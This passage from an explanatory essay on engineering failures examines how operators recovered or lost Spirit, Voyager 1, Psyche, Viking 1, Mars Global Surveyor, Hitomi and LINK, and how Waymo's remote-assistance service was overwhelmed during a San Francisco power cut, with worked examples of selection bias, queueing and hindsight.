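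Onboard routines did little of the repair work, but they affected how much time people had to respond. Psyche's routine stopped the thrusters and left the craft coasting safely. On Spirit, the routine that restarted the computer kept the error going, and the battery's protective circuit stopped the drain.

### Why rescues make repair look easier than it is

These cases all ended well, which is partly why such detailed accounts exist. If a fault destroys the receiver or permanently drains the battery, operators have little evidence and no way to test an explanation. Such a loss may appear in the records only as a failure of unknown cause.

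Failure records have a similar selection bias, which could be large here. Suppose 100 spacecraft have serious faults, 40 of them lose contact before anyone can respond, and operators repair 45 of the other 60. The true repair rate is 45 percent, but it is 75 percent among craft that stayed in contact and 100 percent in a collection of famous rescues.

The missions also had unusual access to experts. Spirit's fault came in its third week on Mars, when the people who had built and tested the rover were still working on it. JPL could search its large staff for people who understood computers from the 1970s. The owner of a small commercial satellite may have neither the original builders nor a large staff to call on.

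A successful repair can seem more certain in hindsight than it was. Three months into Voyager 1's outage, project manager Suzanne Dodd said it "would be the biggest miracle if we get it back," as quoted in Live Science's *NASA's Voyager 1 probe hasn't 'spoken' in 3 months*. At that point the team had no memory readout and suspected the wrong kind of fault.

Voyager 1's backup flight data computer, by contrast, never returned to service after its memory failed in October 1981. The craft was then four years old, far closer to Earth and supported by a much larger team. The operators may have had less reason to attempt a repair, because the main computer was still working.

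## Case reports: corrections that fell short or caused the loss

Spirit, Voyager 1 and Psyche recovered because their operators' commands could still reach them. Viking 1 and Mars Global Surveyor went silent because of commands their operators had sent to correct other problems.

### Viking 1: battery settings in the antenna's memory

By 1982 the Viking 1 lander was the last of the four Viking spacecraft still working at Mars, and three of its four batteries had lost much of their capacity. Engineers decided to change the charging routine to discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. They sent the new instructions on 19 November, and the lander's next transmission never arrived.

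Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes four months of recovery attempts. The operators first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, but soon realised that the battery instructions had overwritten the data for pointing the main antenna. Those data should have kept the antenna aimed at Earth until 1994. With battery settings in their place, the antenna would point at Earth only by chance, on particular days and at particular times.

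One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna, so the mistake cut off communication in both directions. Ten months earlier, the operators had installed a safeguard against losing the second receiver, which would make the lander start transmitting by itself if it heard nothing for about two months. The safeguard couldn't help in November because the signal would have left through the same misdirected antenna.

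The operators used an old simulation program to work out where the antenna was pointing, and sent commands at high power, hoping enough of the signal would reach it from the side. They later wrote new software to send 30 commands every 20 minutes, because loading each command by hand took two minutes. None of this worked, and the mission ended in March 1983.

The operators had assumed the memory they were writing to was free. If they had run the battery instructions through the simulation program before sending them, they might have seen the antenna turn away. A routine on the lander could also have restored the pointing data from a protected copy after a long silence.

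### Mars Global Surveyor: correcting a harmless difference

The loss of the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor began with a mismatch, harmless in itself, between settings in its two redundant control systems, which were supposed to be identical. In September 2005 operators updated the angle at which the main antenna would point in contingency mode, a protective state similar to safe mode. They updated the two systems at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision.

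NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) calls the difference between the copies "numerically inconsequential". But it showed up in a later memory readout, and in June 2006 the operators tried to make the copies match but specified the wrong memory addresses. The command disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna angle for contingency mode.

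Neither error had any effect for five months. On 2 November a command to turn the panels away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault protection treated this as a stuck joint, switched to a spare drive controller and put the craft into contingency mode. The craft's orientation in that mode left one battery facing the Sun, and it overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging, so it ended that battery's charge too early on every orbit. The other battery couldn't power the whole craft, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

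The operators had one 13-minute contact after the panel jammed. They saw many alarms, but they also saw that the panel was moving freely on the spare controller, and nothing suggested immediate danger. At the next contact, two hours later, they detected no signal. Radio science equipment on the ground had recorded a signal too faint for the main receivers, but the team didn't discover the recording until the following week.

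A single mistaken command had therefore caused the emergency and prevented the craft from reporting it.

The operators had assumed that the June command changed the right settings. They could have tested this by reading the memory back and comparing it with what they intended, and they had five months to do so. The power software also relied on the assumption that a hot battery was a full one. A check of the battery's voltage before the software cut off the charge might have shown otherwise.

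NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures but the procedures were inadequate. The mission had just begun its fourth extension, with a reduced budget and staff. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts had caused the loss, though it judged that such cuts can increase risk.

The operators could also have left the two numbers as they were. A correction is worth sending only if the error is likely to do more harm than a mistake in the correction would, and this error could do almost no harm.

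### Hitomi: a safe mode with the wrong signs

The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by Japan's space agency JAXA, traces the loss to the satellite's attempt to stop a rotation that didn't exist.

Hitomi kept track of its orientation with gyroscopes, which respond quickly but drift, and with star trackers, cameras that are slower but don't drift. The software compared the two to estimate the gyroscopes' error, then subtracted it. After each turn to a new target, the software restarted this estimate with settings that let it change quickly. The estimate would briefly jump too high until star-tracker readings brought it down. The designers chose these settings to give astronomers more observing time.

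On 26 March the star tracker found its stars after a turn but lost them again almost at once. The error estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, although the true error was close to zero. After subtracting this estimate, the software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating. It tried to stop the rotation with the reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft, and this made the satellite rotate. The star tracker recovered within about four minutes, but by then the measured and calculated orientations differed by more than one degree, and the software was programmed to ignore the star tracker when the difference was that large.

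The table gives approximate times from JAXA's reconstruction. The angles assume a steady 21.7 degrees per hour from 04:10.

| Time in Japan | Event | Angle turned so far |
|---|---|---|
| 04:10 | The star tracker loses its stars, and the false estimate remains | 0 degrees |
| 04:14 | The star tracker recovers, but the software rejects its readings | 1.4 degrees |
| 05:49 | Contact through a station in Spain | 36 degrees |
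| 07:31 | Second contact through Spain | 73 degrees |
| 09:52 | Contact through a station in Australia | 124 degrees |
| 10:08 | The wheels reach their limit, and the thrusters take over | 130 degrees |
| 10:37 | The satellite breaks apart | Spinning rapidly |

Hitomi had a sun sensor that could have revealed the rotation. The satellite normally stayed within 30 degrees of a fixed angle to the Sun, and at this rate it would have left that range in less than 90 minutes. But the sensor was accurate only to 20 degrees, and the designers worried that it would trigger safe mode unnecessarily. They had the software check the calculated orientation instead, which was wrong. During the three contacts, the satellite's data showed the wrong orientation, but the operators had planned those passes only to measure its distance and did not check its condition.

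The wheels kept gaining momentum because the magnetic devices that normally remove it also depended on the calculated orientation. When the wheels reached their limit, Hitomi entered a safe mode that uses thrusters. This response was suitable because the safe mode switched to spare gyroscopes and found the Sun with the sun sensor.

But the thruster settings were wrong. Operators had replaced them on 28 February, after extending a boom that changed how the satellite's mass was distributed. An employee of a support company had copied numbers from one software tool to another without knowing that negative values had to be entered as positive ones. The employee was doing the task for the first time, and the tools had no manual. A colleague was supposed to run a simulation, but was asked orally and wasn't told that the new settings needed checking. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that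 anyone had verified the settings.

Because the signs were wrong, the thrusters kept turning the satellite in the same direction even when the controller requested the opposite. The satellite spun faster until both solar panels broke off. JAXA estimates that they break off at about 150 degrees per second, some 25,000 times the speed of the rotation that started the problem.

Hitomi's designers had assumed the spacecraft would never go without star tracker data long enough for its calculated orientation to go badly wrong. JAXA now tells its projects not to ignore a star tracker for long, and to check the orientation against a sun sensor or the power from the solar panels. It also requires a simulator test for any new control settings that engineers did not verify before launch.

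According to JAXA, a sun-sensor check could have triggered a different safe mode, which uses the wheels and resets the false estimate. Hitomi would then have survived that morning, but the wrong thruster settings would have remained in memory until the next emergency. The thruster routine could have guarded against those settings by measuring whether its first firings slowed the spin and stopping if they didn't.

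### LINK: two reaction wheels within weeks

In early July 2026 the start-up Katalyst Space Technologies launched a spacecraft, LINK, to catch NASA's Swift telescope, which was sinking towards the atmosphere, and push it into a higher orbit. Katalyst built LINK for $30 million and launched it nine months after winning the contract. By the end of the month, LINK had spun out of control and briefly lost contact, according to Billings in *Rescue mission to save NASA’s Swift space telescope is imperiled in orbit*. Two of its three reaction wheels were not working, and a set of small thrusters had lost some function.

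In *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* (Foust, 2026), the company's chief executive, Ghonhee Lee, said the software, guidance system and hardware had interacted in ways that ground tests had not revealed. He said this overheated the power electronics and burned out switches for the first wheel, but the wheels themselves had not malfunctioned. The second wheel failed in a "slightly different" situation, which Lee did not describe.

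The second wheel's failure doesn't establish a shared cause. The wheel may have failed because its electronics had the same weakness as the first wheel's, because it had to work harder after the first was lost, or for an unrelated reason. If each wheel had an independent 5 percent chance of failing in the first month, at least two of the three would fail on 0.7 percent of missions. That is rare, but its rarity doesn't show which explanation is correct. One mission is also too little data to estimate a beta factor, the fraction of failures that come from shared causes.

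A spacecraft needs at least three wheels to turn freely in every direction without using thrusters, so LINK had no spare. Its engineers, helped by NASA specialists, regained control with the thrusters. This used so much propellant that LINK could no longer raise Swift's orbit by a useful amount, and its ability to grip the telescope was also in doubt. On 19 August NASA and Katalyst abandoned the rescue. Lee still hoped to bring LINK close enough to photograph Swift.

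Lee's account suggests that Katalyst's tests had not covered the conditions that overheated the electronics. If the heating was slow enough, a temperature monitor could have switched off the first wheel before its switches burned out. A fourth wheel would have helped if the failures were unrelated, but much less if every wheel's electronics had the same weakness. The thrusters worked as a backup for steering, but they used propellant that the rescue required. With more propellant, LINK might still have carried out the rescue, whatever had disabled the wheels, provided it could grip the telescope.

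### Waymo: many cars asking for help at once

Waymo's driverless taxis are much easier to reach than a spacecraft, but a car that has to wait for advice is effectively out of reach while the remote workers who give advice are busy. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and then wait for the answer.

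Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections in one day during a large power cut, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's regulator, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. Of all 1,593 stops, over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

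A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a service can be overwhelmed. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1 percent chance of asking for help in any minute, and ten workers can together answer 20 requests a minute. On average, eight cars ask each minute. If the cars ask independently, requests will exceed 20 in fewer than one out of every 10,000 minutes, so the service seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

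Now suppose a power cut raises the chance to 4 percent. At first 32 cars send requests every minute, and a queue forms. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 500 cars are still moving, since 4 percent of 500 is 20. The other 300 are stuck. Requests per moving car have only quadrupled, but the typical wait has risen from seconds to about 15 minutes.

Real queues can be worse, because a stopped car may block others. In an article for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

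The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called it 31 times and that one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The agency's records also conflict with Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. But the city cautions that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

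Waymo had sized its help service assuming that requests would be scattered. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers served some 3,000 cars nationwide. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

An alarm on the number of requests could have prompted Waymo to act sooner, and the company has since added one. Its managers told a city hearing that they hadn't paused the service immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They had also relied on the utility's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return.

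ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now notify all its cars of a regional power cut, so they don't need to check with a human at each dark traffic light. One message can replace hundreds of requests, but it also removes a human check from all those cars at once, so a mistake in how they handle dark intersections could affect the whole fleet. A car that asks for help and gets no reply within a minute also needs a fallback, such as pulling over beyond the intersection, because waiting in a traffic lane isn't safe.

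### How much could anyone have foreseen?

Investigators start from a known loss and work backwards, which can make the path to it look obvious. The people involved saw many warnings, most of which were not followed by a loss. Hitomi's star trackers had problems 19 times before the final turn, and the satellite survived every time. Suppose one mission in 50 is lost, each mission has 20 unexplained anomalies, and every loss can be traced to one of them. Then only one anomaly in 1,000 leads to a loss, and operators who stopped work for every anomaly would get little done.

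Hindsight also weakens later judgements about what people should have known. Prokop's review did not include Viking 1 among the incidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but the reviewers already knew how the mission had ended.

Evidence from before a loss is more convincing. Before Mars Global Surveyor's operators wrote to the wrong memory addresses, NASA had already lost Viking 1 to a misplaced memory write that turned its antenna away from Earth. Reviewers of Hitomi's design had discussed the jump in the estimated gyroscope error and decided not to change the settings, though some disagreed. San Francisco dispatchers had already called Waymo's emergency line five times in June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

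Many of the missing safeguards also didn't require anyone to predict the whole chain of events. An operator who reads memory back after every change can catch a misplaced command without knowing that it will later overheat a battery. A simulator test can reveal a sign error regardless of what later causes the thrusters to fire.

Such checks have drawbacks that are easy to overlook after a loss. Hitomi's designers had reason to leave out the sun sensor, since every unnecessary safe mode would have interrupted observations. Suppose the sensor had caused ten false alarms over the planned three-year mission, each stopping observations for two days. The mission would have lost 20 of its 1,095 days. Counting only observing time, the sensor would have been worth using if it reduced the chance of an early loss by about two percentage points. The designers could have made this comparison before launch,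 although they would have had to guess the size of the reduction.

It is too early to judge the LINK case. Lee has said that the ground tests did not reveal the conditions that damaged the first wheel, but has not said whether a longer test programme would have included them. Katalyst also had reason to hurry, because Swift could have burned up within months.
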